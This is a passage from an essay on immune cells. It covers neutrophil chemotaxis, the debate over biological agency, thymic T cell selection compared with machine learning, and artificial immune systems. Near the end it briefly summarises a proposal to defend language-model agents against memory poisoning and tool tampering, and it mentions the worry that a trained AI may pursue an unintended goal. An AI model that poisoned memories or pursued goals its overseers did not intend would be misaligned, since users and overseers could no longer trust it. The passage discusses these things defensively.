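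Bacteria give off short protein fragments that begin with a chemically modified amino acid, formyl-methionine. Most experiments use one called fMLP. The fragments diffuse away from the bacterium and become more dilute with distance, so a neutrophil that keeps crawling towards higher concentrations will reach their source.

Unlike *E. coli*, which has to compare chemical concentrations over time, a neutrophil is large enough to compare them at different points on its surface. Defrancesco says in *How Cells Find Their Way* that some cells can follow a gradient even when the concentration differs by only a few per cent between the cell's front and back.

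The usual explanation is that attractant sets off two signals inside the cell. One is fast, excites the machinery of movement and stays close to the receptors that produced it. The other is slower, inhibits the same machinery and spreads through the whole cell, so it comes to reflect the average across the surface. Let S(x) be the percentage of receptors that have attractant bound to them at point x, and S̄ the average over the cell. In the simplest version of the model, the response at x settles at

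R(x) = S(x) − S̄

If the concentration S rises from 10 to 50 everywhere, the response jumps because inhibition lags behind, then returns to zero as inhibition catches up. In a gradient with S at 52 on one side and 48 on the other, the average is 50, and the response settles at +2 on the higher side and −2 on the lower. The overall level cancels out, much as it does when *E. coli* adapts, but the difference between the two sides still shows the gradient's direction.

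The cell then has to turn that small difference into a definite front and rear. *Phosphoinositide Signaling in Immune Cell Migration* describes how an enzyme called PI3K makes a particular lipid at the front, while another enzyme, PTEN, breaks it down at the rear. The lipid attracts proteins that make actin grow into filaments, which push the membrane forward. According to The Scientist's *Neutrophil chemotaxis revisited*, the protein myosin contracts the rear and helps it detach from the surface. In *A Mathematical Model for Neutrophil Gradient Sensing and Polarization*, Onsum and Rao (2007) modelled the known behaviour of PI3K and the Rho GTPases, a family of molecular switches, and found this behaviour sufficient for both sensing a gradient and forming a front and a rear.

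Neutrophils can appear to be heading for a target even without a gradient to follow. In *Integrating Conflicting Chemotactic Signals*, Foxman, Kunkel and Butcher (1999) let neutrophils crawl from a well under a layer of agarose gel in which the attractant LTB4 was equally concentrated everywhere. When tracking began, 27 of 43 cells were heading away from the well. About half had turned more than 90 degrees from their original direction after five minutes, and about 90 per cent had after ten. Most cells in view had come from the well, and neutrophils tend to keep moving in the same direction. A viewer who saw a bacterium ahead of one of them would probably have called it a chase. The researchers therefore corrected for each cell's starting direction before counting any movement as a response to a gradient, but nobody can make that correction for a single cell in a film.

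### When signals conflict

A neutrophil on its way to an infection meets several attractants. Blood vessel walls carry some of them, including LTB4 and the protein IL-8, and the cell has to move away from these to go further. Foxman, Campbell and Butcher (1997), in *Multistep Navigation and the Combinatorial Control of Leukocyte Chemotaxis*, placed sources of two attractants in various arrangements near neutrophils. Under a wide range of conditions, the cells moved down the gradient of a nearby source towards a distant source of the other attractant. They could also climb one gradient until the attractant was too concentrated to guide them, and then follow the second.

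The 1999 experiments showed how cells might do this. When IL-8 and LTB4 came from two wells at equal distances and at an angle to each other, neutrophils headed between the wells, as if adding the two pulls together. Cells that only added pulls would get stuck wherever two opposite ones were equal, but the neutrophils also gave more weight to attractants they had newly met than to those they had been near for some time. Foxman and her colleagues suggested that this memory comes from a delay in adaptation and lets a cell travel from one source to the next.

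Neutrophils may do more than add signals together. They can swing back and forth between opposing gradients, and *Oscillatory Behavior of Neutrophils under Opposing Chemoattractant Gradients Supports a Winner-Take-All Mechanism* attributes this to one signal dominating at a time. According to *Convergent and Divergent Migratory Patterns of Human Neutrophils inside Microfluidic Mazes*, researchers don't completely understand how neutrophils combine signals.

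Treating the neutrophil as a hunter wrongly predicts that it will move toward one of the two wells rather than into the gap between them, because a hunter who wants either of two animals goes after one. The same assumption predicts the cell's movement much better when one signal comes from the infection itself.

*An intracellular signaling hierarchy determines direction of migration in opposing chemotactic gradients* (Heit and Tavener, 2002) compared two classes of attractant. IL-8 and LTB4 are "intermediary" signals, which neutrophils encounter on the way to an infection. fMLP and C5a, a fragment of one of the body's own defensive proteins, are "end-target" signals, which come from the site of infection. When the two classes came from opposite directions, the cells moved toward the end-target signal even when its concentration was a thousandth of the other's.

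They traced this preference to two chains of signals inside the cell. Intermediary attractants work through PI3K, while end-target attractants work through an enzyme called p38 MAPK, which also suppresses the PI3K chain. LPS, a molecule from the outer membrane of many bacteria, can activate p38 without attracting the cells, and it too stopped them from migrating towards intermediary attractants. When drugs blocked p38, the cells preferred intermediary attractants instead, and even left an area containing end-target attractant to reach them, with a response two to five times as strong as expected.

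Someone who knew only that the function of neutrophils is to kill microbes could have guessed the ranking, because signs of a nearby microbe should count for more than a general alarm. They could not have guessed the effect of blocking p38. Knowing the cell's function is enough to guess the ranking, without assuming that the cell has the goal of reaching microbes. The cells follow chemical signals that are a proxy for microbes. *Neutrophil diversity and function in health and disease* notes that end-target signals can come from injury as well as from pathogens, and in the laboratory neutrophils move toward a well of fMLP that contains no bacteria.

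### Swarms and mazes

Neutrophils also attract one another. In 2013 Tim Lämmermann and colleagues damaged small spots in the skin of living mice and watched the response with a microscope that can image the inside of tissue. Cell death at each spot drew in neutrophils, which released the attractant LTB4. This amplified the original signal and drew in more neutrophils from further away, until they formed a dense cluster that sealed the wound. Biologists call this swarming. Each cell only has to respond to the attractant around it and needs no information about the swarm's size or shape.

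A signal that attracts cells and makes them release more of it could continue indefinitely. In 2021 Korbinian Kienle, Lämmermann and others reported that an enzyme called GRK2 stops this process in neutrophils. When the cells meet a high concentration of their own attractants, GRK2 makes the receptors for those attractants less sensitive, and the cells stop moving. *Combinatorial depletions of G-protein coupled receptor kinases in immune cells* reports that neutrophils without GRK2 travelled twice as far as normal ones in gradients of swarm attractants and kept moving where the concentration was high. Their responses through the receptors for fMLP and C5a did not increase in this way.

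In infected mice, Kienle and colleagues found that neutrophils without GRK2 covered more tissue, but this didn't help clear the bacteria, because the cells formed looser clusters that were worse at containing them. If we took the individual cell's goal to be "find bacteria", we would wrongly predict that covering more tissue would help. "Contain the infection" gives a better prediction, but it describes what the swarm achieves, and it is easier to think of once the result is known.

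Luke Tweedy and colleagues showed in 2020 that crawling cells can find their way through mazes, including one copied from the hedge maze at Hampton Court. They used soil amoebae of the genus *Dictyostelium* and mouse pancreatic cancer cells rather than neutrophils. The cells navigated by breaking down the attractant around them. At a fork, a dead end contains only a limited amount of attractant, which soon runs low, while fresh attractant keeps diffusing in through the branch that leads to the exit. The concentration therefore becomes higher in the correct branch, and cells at the fork can turn into it without exploring the other.

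Tweedy and colleagues could calculate when the cells would choose badly. Accuracy depended on how fast the cells moved, how fast the attractant diffused and how complicated the path was, and certain combinations sent cells the wrong way. The cells' good choices look like foresight, and an observer who supposed that the cells wanted to get out would correctly predict them. But the supposed desire is the same when cells choose badly, so it can't explain why they choose well in some conditions and badly in others.

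Bourrat and colleagues describe this trade-off in general terms. Explanations that refer to goals can be shorter, need less calculation and suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they may omit critical details and lead to wrong conclusions. In these experiments, the word "goal" was most useful for predicting what healthy cells do in conditions like those in which they evolved, and of little use for predicting what happens when someone removes a part or builds a misleading maze.

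### Does biology need the concept of agency?

Few biologists object to describing a neutrophil as if it had a goal. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh went further and called agency a property that scientists can observe. They defined it as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. They stressed that agency in this sense involves neither consciousness nor intention. Ball considers their definition typical of the field.

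They argue that research focused on genes doesn't fully explain how an organism's traits develop, how offspring come to resemble their parents, or how complicated new traits such as the insect wing arise. They think that studying how organisms respond to their surroundings will help fill these gaps. They also argue that the behaviour of the parts often depends on the state of the whole, so an explanation built only from the parts will be incomplete.

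DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply that agency is a concept "without a research program". They accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, but argue that natural selection explains why organisms have such behaviour and feedback mechanisms explain how it works, which leaves nothing for agency to explain. In their example, saying that a wound heals because the body is an agent with the goal of healing doesn't predict when healing will fail, while a description of the signals between cells might.

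They also deny that dependence on context calls for a new kind of explanation. A stem cell becomes one type of cell or another depending on signals from the surrounding tissue, and biologists deal with this by including the tissue in their account of the mechanism. No one can test the claim that the whole cell, as distinct from its parts, controls what happens inside it, because an experimenter can't change the whole without changing some part.

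DiFrisco and Gawne attribute the appeal of agency in biology to human psychology. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of two triangles and a circle moving about, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing or helping one another. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that talk of agency in cells extends the same habit. When defenders of biological agency say that an organism "participates" in its own development, the phrase makes sense only because we know what it is for a patient to participate in their own treatment. But a patient can refuse to participate, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a neutrophil.

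Sultan thinks her critics have misunderstood her. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), she says there is nothing "supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about agency, which she regards as the outcome of physical processes without desire or intention. She considers it a testable hypothesis that agency is widespread. This answers the charge of mysticism, but not the complaint that the concept of agency explains nothing more. If agency is the outcome of known processes, biologists still need to learn something from it that they don't already know from studying those processes.

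In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of treating agency as a rival to explanation by mechanisms, when in his view it is a phenomenon that mechanisms produce. Nobody says that photosynthesis is an empty concept because it consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. He also argues that saying natural selection accounts for goal-directed behaviour is no more informative than saying it accounts for vision, which leaves the optics and neuroscience of vision unexplained.

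He is right that a property can be real even though its parts explain it. But biologists have good reason to use the term "photosynthesis", because they can say which processes belong to it, measure its rate and predict that it will stop in the dark. Nobody can yet do the same for agency. The comparison with vision is also unfair to DiFrisco and Gawne, who leave it to the study of mechanisms to explain how a behaviour works, just as optics and neuroscience explain how eyes work.

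Ball answers that viewers of the triangles did detect agency but put it in the wrong place, since Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to tell a story. He doubts that anyone has ever seen movements of that kind where nothing was goal-directed. Rogers's film is close to a counterexample, because viewers see the bacterium fleeing, though neither the bacterium nor anyone else planned its path. Ball also says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its host as truly as a fox pursues a hare. But phages can't propel themselves, and they drift until they bump into a bacterium. DiFrisco and Gawne have good reason to worry about the habit of reading agency into movement if even a writer who has thought about agency for years can see a chase there.

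### Both sides and the neutrophil

Sultan, Moczek and Walsh's definition doesn't fit the neutrophil very well. The chase helps the body persist, but not the neutrophil, which usually dies at the site of infection. Neutrophil deaths there can help start a swarm. The definition also includes function, and pursuing microbes is certainly a neutrophil's function, but appealing to function brings back natural selection, the explanation that agency was supposed to add to.

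Defenders can reply that the animal is the agent and the neutrophil one of its parts. Newman, Benítez and colleagues, in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, who are sympathetic to agency in single cells, write that "no cell in an animal is an independent agent at any stage". If so, the field's favourite film of a cell acting as an agent doesn't show one, or at most shows an agent with very little independence. (Whether something must maintain itself to be an agent at all is a separate argument.)

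The neutrophil is also a problem for DiFrisco and Gawne, who say that attributing goals is arbitrary without natural selection or a person who can report what they want. If a stem cell fails to develop and dies, they ask, was dying its goal? Heit and Tavener didn't need to see how things turned out for their neutrophils. They set two signals against each other, found a stable preference at odds of a thousand to one, located the chain of signals responsible and reversed the preference by blocking it. That shows what the cell gives priority to now, without requiring us to know how neutrophils evolved. The same design would work on a machine. Researchers could put two of its apparent targets in conflict, see which wins and at what odds, then look inside for the cause.

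The experiment doesn't single out one goal, since the neutrophil's priority could be either fMLP or whatever keeps p38 active. DiFrisco and Gawne could also point out that this was ordinary research into mechanisms and nobody needed the concept of agency to do it. They seem to be right about that. "Goal" here is a convenient name for something the mechanism does, and they go too far only in saying that the name would be arbitrary.

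### A prediction that would decide it

DiFrisco and Gawne say that to justify a separate notion of agency, its defenders would have to show that it sometimes assigns different goals from those natural selection would suggest, and presumably that it leads to different predictions. Fulda, who defends biological agency, similarly requires any account of it to show that explanations can't do without it.

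Newman and colleagues think that an agent can respond to the same situation in more than one way, and that this may be due neither to chance nor to anything a deterministic description could capture. So they ask whether cells ever do things that mechanisms can't explain, even after researchers have accounted for every apparently relevant factor. But researchers couldn't tell such behavior apart from behavior caused by a factor they had missed. In the experiments on memory, two neutrophils in identical gradients could head in different directions, which might have passed for a free choice before Foxman and colleagues looked at where the cells had been.

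The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell describes agency as acting in the world for reasons of one's own, but he told Quanta Magazine that he distrusts definitions that sort everything into agents and non-agents. His colleague Henry Potter thinks the way to make agency scientific is to develop measurements of its different dimensions. Such measurements would need to predict something other than what they measure. For example, one could score several kinds of crawling cell by how many sorts of disturbance they recover from, then see whether the scores predict how well the cells get through an unfamiliar maze. If the scores predicted this better than a model built from receptors, diffusion and speed, agency would be a useful quantity; otherwise, it would only summarize things biologists had already measured. The same kind of test could be used on systems that aren't alive.

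Sultan, Moczek and Walsh claim that a system, as a whole, adjusts its parts in pursuit of its goals, which suggests a more direct test. If this is true of a neutrophil whose goal is to reach microbes, the cell should use other parts to reach them when an experimenter disables the part it normally uses. It should sometimes manage this even when none of its ancestors ever met the disturbance, so that natural selection can't have prepared a response. Someone relying on mechanisms alone would predict recovery only after identifying a second pathway, or some general feedback that compensates for the damage. Both sides would have to state their predictions before the experiment, since either can explain any result afterwards.

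Neither side has made such a forecast for the neutrophil in these exchanges. Quanta Magazine reports that no proper theory of agency exists yet, and Ball leaves it to a future theory to explain how organisms rank their goals and settle conflicts between them. But Heit and Tavener's work with drugs comes close to the experiment needed. Neutrophils did not evolve with synthetic p38 inhibitors, and the cells that received them went towards the intermediary signals instead of finding another way to prioritise signs of infection. A defender of agency could say that the cells had no time to adjust, since the experiment was short and designed to answer a different question. The defender could also say that the drug removed the goal itself rather than a means of reaching it. But in that case the goal depended on one signalling pathway, and DiFrisco and Gawne would be right that explaining it requires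 studying that pathway rather than appealing to the cell as a whole.

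## How the thymus trains T cells, and the comparison with machine learning

Neutrophils follow chemical signals that their ancestors also met, so the response could evolve by natural selection. T cells, another kind of white blood cell, also have to deal with viruses that no ancestor met. Each developing T cell makes the gene for its receptor by joining pieces of DNA more or less at random, and more than 10¹⁵ different receptors are possible. Some will fit a new virus, but others will fit the body's own molecules. According to *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development*, each individual must therefore at least partly learn afresh which targets to spare.

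Immunologists often call this learning "education" or "training", and some now analyse it with the mathematics of machine learning. However, the process resembles the training of a model rather than the behaviour of an agent.

### What a T cell inspects

Cells throughout the body cut up some of the proteins they make and display the pieces, called peptides, on their surface, attached to MHC molecules. A healthy cell displays only self-peptides, which come from the body's own proteins. An infected cell also displays pieces of viral protein, and a killer T cell whose receptor fits one of these pieces can destroy the infected cell. Most of the peptides that killer T cells inspect are nine amino acids long.

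T cells mature in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone. *To Be or Not to Be* (Zúñiga, 2026) describes two stages of screening there. Positive selection keeps cells whose receptors can bind the body's own MHC molecules with a self-peptide attached. The survivors move to the inner part of the thymus for negative selection, which removes cells that react strongly to self-peptides. Cells there display peptides typical of other tissues, so a T cell can be exposed to pieces of liver or skin protein without leaving the thymus. If it reacts strongly to one, it either dies or becomes a regulatory T cell, which restrains other T cells.

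*How does the immune system learn to distinguish between good and evil?* describes the classic evidence, a 1988 experiment in which Kisielow and colleagues engineered mice so that every T cell carried a receptor for H-Y, a peptide that only males make. Almost all the developing T cells died in the thymus in males, but most matured in females with the same MHC molecule.

Negative selection is less thorough when the T cells are a normal mixture. Scientific American's *Why Your Immune System Doesn't Eat You Alive* reports that a Stanford team found killer T cells specific for H-Y in blood donors at a frequency of about one in 68,000 in women and one in 200,000 in men. If the women's figure is what men would have without selection, about a third of the men's H-Y cells had escaped deletion. For another self-peptide, *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* reports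 only about 1.4 times as many matching cells in mice that lacked the peptide as in normal mice. *Humanized Mice Reveal New Insights Into the Thymic Selection*, however, describes "profound yet incomplete" deletion of human T cells that recognised the peptide MART1.

### Learning from a sample

Some T cells that could attack the body escape negative selection, partly because a T cell spends only a few days in the inner thymus. Mora and Walczak (2023), in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, cite an estimate that it meets about 7,000 self-peptides there, or 2 to 10 per cent of the total. Yet most people never develop a serious autoimmune disease. Either something outside the thymus restrains the cells that escape, or negative selection also removes cells that would have attacked peptides they never met. The second possibility would be generalisation, which means correct performance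 on cases not met in training.

Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020), in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*, first tried the idea on languages. In their computer model, six-letter motifs stood for T cell receptors, and a motif reacted to any string it matched in at least three adjacent positions. They deleted every motif that reacted to any of 500 short strings of English, about a page of text. Then they tested the surviving motifs on new English strings and on strings of Xhosa, a South African language. More motifs reacted to the Xhosa than to the English.

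This worked because each motif reacts to several similar strings, which immunologists call cross-reactivity. In a plain-language account from Radboudumc (2020), Wortel gives the example of a T cell that would react to the French word "fièvre". If "chèvre" is in the thymus and "fièvre" isn't, the cell may still react to "chèvre" and die. When the researchers required a perfect match, there was no generalisation. When one matching letter was enough, the motifs reacted to nearly everything, and selection often wiped out the whole repertoire.

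The effect nearly disappeared with real peptides. Most HIV peptides in the model looked more like human peptides than like other HIV peptides, so deleting the receptors that recognised human peptides also removed receptors that recognised HIV. Wortel writes that the T cells had generalised "the wrong thing". The results improved when the training peptides were less redundant, for instance when the researchers favoured peptides with rare amino acids. Nobody knows whether the thymus does anything similar.

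### Meyer and colleagues' model

In *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) asked how much negative selection reduces the reaction against the body. They started from two conditions that must hold for any learner to generalise: the training and test cases must come from the same or very similar distributions, and similar cases must tend to have similar outcomes.

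To check the match between training and test cases, they estimated how common each self-peptide is in the thymus and in 29 other human tissues. They kept only peptides that should bind a common form of MHC, and only the six positions in each peptide that matter most to a T cell's receptor. This left 426,316 self-peptides, out of 64 million possible six-amino-acid sequences. The peptides' abundance varied more than ten-million-fold, but those common in the thymus tended to be common elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.76. Only 0.6 per cent of the body's peptides were missing from the thymus.

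Cross-reactivity satisfies the condition about similar cases. Meyer and colleagues used a program called BATMAN to predict which peptides each receptor can bind, and set it so that a typical receptor binds about 1,000 of the 64 million. Self-peptides also resemble one another more than they would by chance. A receptor whose best match is a self-peptide can bind 44 other self-peptides on average, compared with 12 if self-peptides were scattered at random. The cell is deleted if it meets any of them in the thymus.

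They then estimated how many different peptides a T cell meets. It visits about five of the displaying cells an hour for two days, or 240 in all, and each displays between 100 and 3,000 different peptides. Many peptides appear on more than one cell, so in the simulations a T cell met between 20,000 and 200,000 different self-peptides. Even at the low end, about 5 per cent of all self-peptides, negative selection cut the reaction against the rest of the body by more than 80 per cent. Sampling roughly 10 per cent cut it by about 90 per cent, and sampling 23 per cent cut it by more than 95 per cent.

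When Meyer and colleagues shuffled the abundances in the thymus, the benefit of selection fell by 10 to 30 per cent. Removing cross-reactivity, so that a cell died only if it met its single best match, left almost no protection.

### How the survival formula works

In the model, the chance that a T cell survives negative selection is

(1 − T)ᵏ

where *T* is the share of all peptide copies in the thymus that its receptor can bind, and *k* is the number of copies it draws at random. On each draw the cell has a chance of 1 − T of missing everything it could bind, and to survive it has to miss *k* times in a row. Suppose *k* is 100,000, which gives about 58,000 different peptides because common ones turn up repeatedly, and consider three receptors:

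| Receptor | Share of thymic peptides it binds | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 per million | 0.7% |
| B | 10 per million | 37% |
| C | 1 per million | 90% |

Suppose too that these peptides are exactly as common in the rest of the body as in the thymus. Before selection, the average receptor binds (50 + 10 + 1)/3, or about 20 per million, of the body's peptides. After selection, the average, weighted by each receptor's chance of surviving, is about 3.8 per million. Selection therefore reduces average binding by 81 per cent while deleting only 57 per cent of the receptors on average, because it nearly always removes A, which would do the most damage, and usually leaves C, which has little in the body to react to.

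The full model behaves in the same way. With 60,000 different peptides sampled, it deletes 58 per cent of the self-reactive receptors but reduces the reaction against the body by 91.6 per cent. Before selection, 52.8 million of the 64 million receptors can bind at least one self-peptide. On those figures, about two thirds of the surviving receptors can still bind a self-peptide, though mostly rare ones. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's press release for the study, *Does your immune system learn like AI?* (2026), wrongly states that 90 per cent of self-reactive T cells die in the thymus.

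### Measurements and assumptions

The 90 per cent figure is a calculation, and nobody has measured it by following a population of T cells out of a thymus. The researchers inferred the abundance of each peptide from the measured activity of the genes that encode it, in human tissues and thymus cells. The rate of five encounters an hour comes from filming slices of thymus under a microscope, and the number of peptides per cell comes from laboratory cell lines. For the main analysis, they retrained BATMAN on data from only ten receptors. It scored 0.704 at predicting which peptides activate a T cell, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

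The model also assumes that T cells draw peptides independently and at random, and that a single match always kills the cell. Despite these assumptions, some of its results are close to earlier estimates. It deletes 35 to 70 per cent of self-reactive cells, depending on how many peptides the cells sample, and the earlier estimates ranged from 37 to 75 per cent.

Mora and Walczak describe an experiment that is harder to reconcile with this account. Researchers sequenced the receptors of dying and surviving T cells and trained neural networks to tell them apart, but the networks couldn't do so for individual receptors. If the receptor largely determines whether a cell dies, its sequence should help predict the outcome. Mora and Walczak suggest that some of the cells may have been dying for unrelated reasons, and that sequencing the two halves of each receptor separately may have lost information.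 Chance could also make the two groups harder to tell apart, since in the model two cells with the same receptor can have different fates.

### Where tolerance fails

Selection among the three receptors can fail if the mix of peptides in the thymus differs from that in the rest of the body. Suppose the peptides that C binds are as rare in the thymus as before but make up 50 per million in the rest of the body. C still survives 90 per cent of the time. The average receptor now binds about 37 per million before selection and 38 after it, so selection has not reduced binding to the body's own peptides.

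Meyer and colleagues looked for real cases of this kind by finding where in the body the targets of receptors almost certain to survive were most common. These targets were most common in the liver, pancreas, pituitary, salivary gland, stomach and testis, all of which autoimmune diseases are known to attack. Selection may also differ between the sexes. Vantomme and Klatzmann (2026), in *Thymic selection of the T cell receptor repertoire is biased toward autoimmunity*, report that in females it leaves more killer T cells that recognise self-molecules linked to autoimmune disease, which may help explain why women get these diseases more often.

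The clearest example of this training failing is a rare inherited disease, autoimmune polyglandular syndrome type 1 (APS1). Patients have mutations in the AIRE gene, which switches on many other tissues' genes in the thymus. Without working AIRE, the thymus displays a narrower sample of the body, and T cells attack the adrenal glands, the parathyroid glands and other organs. Meyer and colleagues simulated the disease by removing 3,361 genes from their thymus data, which eliminated 15 per cent of its peptides. The receptors most likely to survive after this change had targets that were 1.6 times as abundant in tissues that APS1 attacks as in other tissues.

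That comparison overstates the effect of losing AIRE, because the liver, pancreas and testis are APS1 tissues that were already vulnerable in the model with a normal thymus. A better test looks only at receptors whose chance of survival rose by half when the genes were removed. Their targets were about 1.2 times as abundant in APS1 tissues, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. These receptors could also bind 19 of the 21 proteins that an earlier survey identified as targets in patients. Randomly chosen targets did equally well about 3 per cent of the time.

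### Safeguards outside the thymus

The cells that escape do little harm in most people because other mechanisms restrain them. A T cell that meets its target without signs of inflammation can enter a state called anergy, in which it hardly multiplies. This may be why the Stanford team's self-specific cells grew poorly in a dish. Regulatory T cells, which are more self-reactive than ordinary ones, suppress nearby immune responses.

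T cells may also need a quorum to respond. In a 2013 model that Mora and Walczak describe, a response starts only when about 40 T cells recognise the same peptide. After negative selection, 10 to 30 cells would recognise a self-peptide, and 50 to 100 would recognise a foreign one. This idea fits the results of Meyer and colleagues, whose model showed selection cutting the number of receptors for a typical self-peptide from 1,632 to 107. But Mora and Walczak point out that the number of matching cells before selection varies tenfold or a hundredfold between peptides. A self-peptide that starts with 200 matching cells and loses half of them ends up with as many as a foreign peptide that starts with 100 and loses none.

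They also discuss theories in which the immune system responds to change. In these theories, a new stimulus activates T cells quickly and the cells that restrain them more slowly, so a constant stimulus eventually has little effect. They compare this with adaptation in *E. coli*, which also stops responding to a constant level of attractant.

### Sparing the body and recognising microbes

Wortel and colleagues distinguish tolerance, which is not reacting to self, from discrimination, which is reacting more to foreign peptides than to self. The distinction matters because a thymus that deleted every T cell would produce perfect tolerance but no defence against infection. The 90 per cent figure from Meyer and colleagues measures tolerance.

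Distinguishing self-peptides from foreign ones looks much harder. *How different are self and nonself?* (Mayer, Russo and colleagues, 2022) compared the statistics of peptides from human proteins with those from viruses, bacteria and parasites and found them nearly identical. On average, a peptide from a human virus provides only about 0.2 bits of evidence about its origin, and doubling the odds takes a full bit. The paper also considered a classifier that used these statistics and was given ten self-peptides for every foreign one. About half of the peptides it flagged as foreign would be self-peptides, even if its threshold were so strict that it detected only one foreign peptide in a thousand.

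Tiffeau-Mayer, Levine and colleagues argue that real T cells do better because the body's peptides are a fixed list. Human proteins contain about ten million of the nearly 10¹² possible peptides that are nine amino acids long, and T cells can target the peptides that fall between those ten million. In machine learning, memorising the training examples in this way is called overfitting, and it normally ruins performance on new examples. In the peer-reviewed version of their work (2026), they predict that the immune system should be most sensitive to peptides that differ from the body's own by only one or two amino acids.

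This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' result, because the two groups are asking different questions. In the model of the thymus, selection generalises from some self-peptides to others, and the thymus displays almost all of them to one T cell or another. No rule has to separate human peptides from viral ones. The trade-off is in how broadly each receptor reacts. A receptor that binds 1,000 peptides is easy to detect in the thymus, but deleting it also removes some ability to recognise the viral peptides among that 1,000. Meyer and colleagues report that random peptides had about as many matching receptors after selection as before. However, random peptides are an easy test if viral peptides are unusually similar to self-peptides, and the researchers accept that overgeneralisation could hide microbes from the immune system.

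### What carries over to AI

The conditions for generalisation apply to both T cells and neural networks because they concern only how training cases relate to test cases. An AI agent that learned to repair programs from one kind of code may fail on another kind, much as negative selection fails when the thymus displays the wrong sample. A good average can also hide many rare faults, as it does in a repertoire where most receptors can still bind some part of the body.

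Neither lesson depends on the thymus, though. Meyer and colleagues took the conditions from machine learning and used them to explain the thymus. Navlakha, one of the study's senior researchers, says in the press release that the group isn't trying to build AI inspired by the immune system. Someone who cites the study as biological support for a claim about AI is mostly citing ideas that came from machine learning.

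Training in the thymus also differs from training a neural network because it selects among T cells without changing their receptors. *Cellular frustration algorithms for anomaly detection applications* estimates that about 95 per cent of developing T cells die, and whatever the immune system learns is in the make-up of the population that remains. Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts the same set of parameters, so each example can change how the network handles all the others. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the thymus is more like ensemble learning, in which many learners each train on a different part of the data.

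Negative selection can't add anything to a T cell, whereas training could build a representation of a goal inside a network. So if T cells leave the thymus without goals, that is no reason to think that trained networks lack them.

It would be just as wrong to argue that the thymus aims at tolerance and that a trained model must therefore have aims as well. In the model, negative selection lacks even persistence. When the AIRE genes are missing, no signal from the damaged organs changes what the thymus displays, and it goes on deleting cells by the wrong sample. Tolerance is a matter of which inputs set off a response, and a spam filter can generalise about that without pursuing anything. (The worry that an AI trained towards one goal may pursue another comes from a comparison with natural selection, not with the thymus.)

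### Borrowed designs

Engineers can still copy the thymus without claiming that it resembles AI in other ways. In 1994 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues turned negative selection into a method for detecting computer viruses. Their algorithm cuts the protected data into short strings and generates random strings to serve as detectors. It discards every detector that matches the protected data in a set number of adjacent positions, then keeps comparing the rest with the data. A later match means that the data has changed. *Danger Theory* (2008) describes matching of this general kind as central to most artificial immune systems.

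Unlike a T cell, each detector in Forrest's algorithm has to pass a check against all of the protected data, which takes a lot of computation. If a random detector has a 1 per cent chance of matching any one string, its chance of passing a check against 1,000 independent strings is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the program would have to generate about 23,000 candidates for each detector it kept. *Cellular frustration algorithms for anomaly detection applications* proposes correcting faulty detectors a little at a time instead of discarding them, and presents this as faster than the thymus's method.

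The method also treats any change as an intrusion, including an update the owner installed. Bodies have a similar problem. *Artificial Immune Systems (INTROS 2)* (2013) notes that what counts as self changes over a lifetime. Immunologists have responded with other theories of what the immune system detects, but a company can retrain its detectors after each update.

A 2026 proposal extends the borrowing from immunology to language-model agents. It argues that even an agent with good values is vulnerable to attackers who plant false entries in its memory or tamper with its tools. It therefore calls for "agent immunity", which consists of six layers of defence, some of them inside the agent's own reasoning loop, with "vaccines" that adapt to new attacks. It also suggests measuring an autoimmunity rate, or how often the defences intervene when nothing is wrong.

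The autoimmunity rate is worth measuring, but a low rate can mislead. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps, ten of which result from an attack, and its defences wrongly stop 1 per cent of the harmless ones. They will interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times and stop at most ten harmful steps. A defence that never intervened would have an autoimmunity rate of zero. Developers would therefore also need to report how many attacks a defence stops, including kinds they hadn't seen when they built it, and whether an ordinary security filter would do as well. The success of immune systems against viruses doesn't show how an artificial defence would perform on either measure.

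## How antibodies improve, and whose goal an immune response serves

B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, also start with receptors assembled more or less at random. Each receptor is an antibody fixed to the cell's surface. A T cell keeps the receptor it had when it left the thymus, but a B cell can go on mutating its receptor genes during an infection. What an antibody binds is its antigen, and how tightly it binds is its affinity. Over a few weeks, the antibodies against a microbe bind it more and more tightly, a process called affinity maturation.

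### Mutation and selection in the germinal centre

Affinity maturation takes place in germinal centres, clusters of rapidly dividing B cells that form in lymph nodes and similar organs after an infection or vaccination. The cells divide in one part of the cluster, the dark zone, where an enzyme called AID damages their antibody genes, causing mutations. *Immunoglobulins or Antibodies* estimates that these genes mutate about a million times faster than DNA in other cells. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025) gives the average rate as one mutation per 1,000 bases per cell generation. The relevant stretches of the two antibody genes total about 700 bases, so each daughter cell gets about 0.7 new mutations on average.

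The B cells then move to the light zone, where they use their receptors to pick up antigen and display pieces of it to helper T cells. The T cells respond with signals to survive and divide. There are too few T cells to help every B cell, and B cells that bind antigen more tightly are more likely to get help. B cells that get no help die, while the others return to the dark zone to divide and mutate again.

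DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, ran this process over a hundred times from the same starting point. They engineered mice whose B cells all carried one antibody, which binds a chicken protein called IgY, and moved those cells into mice that couldn't form germinal centres. They immunised these mice with IgY and, 15 or 20 days later, sequenced the antibody genes of 8,744 B cells from 119 germinal centres. They then reconstructed a family tree for each centre.

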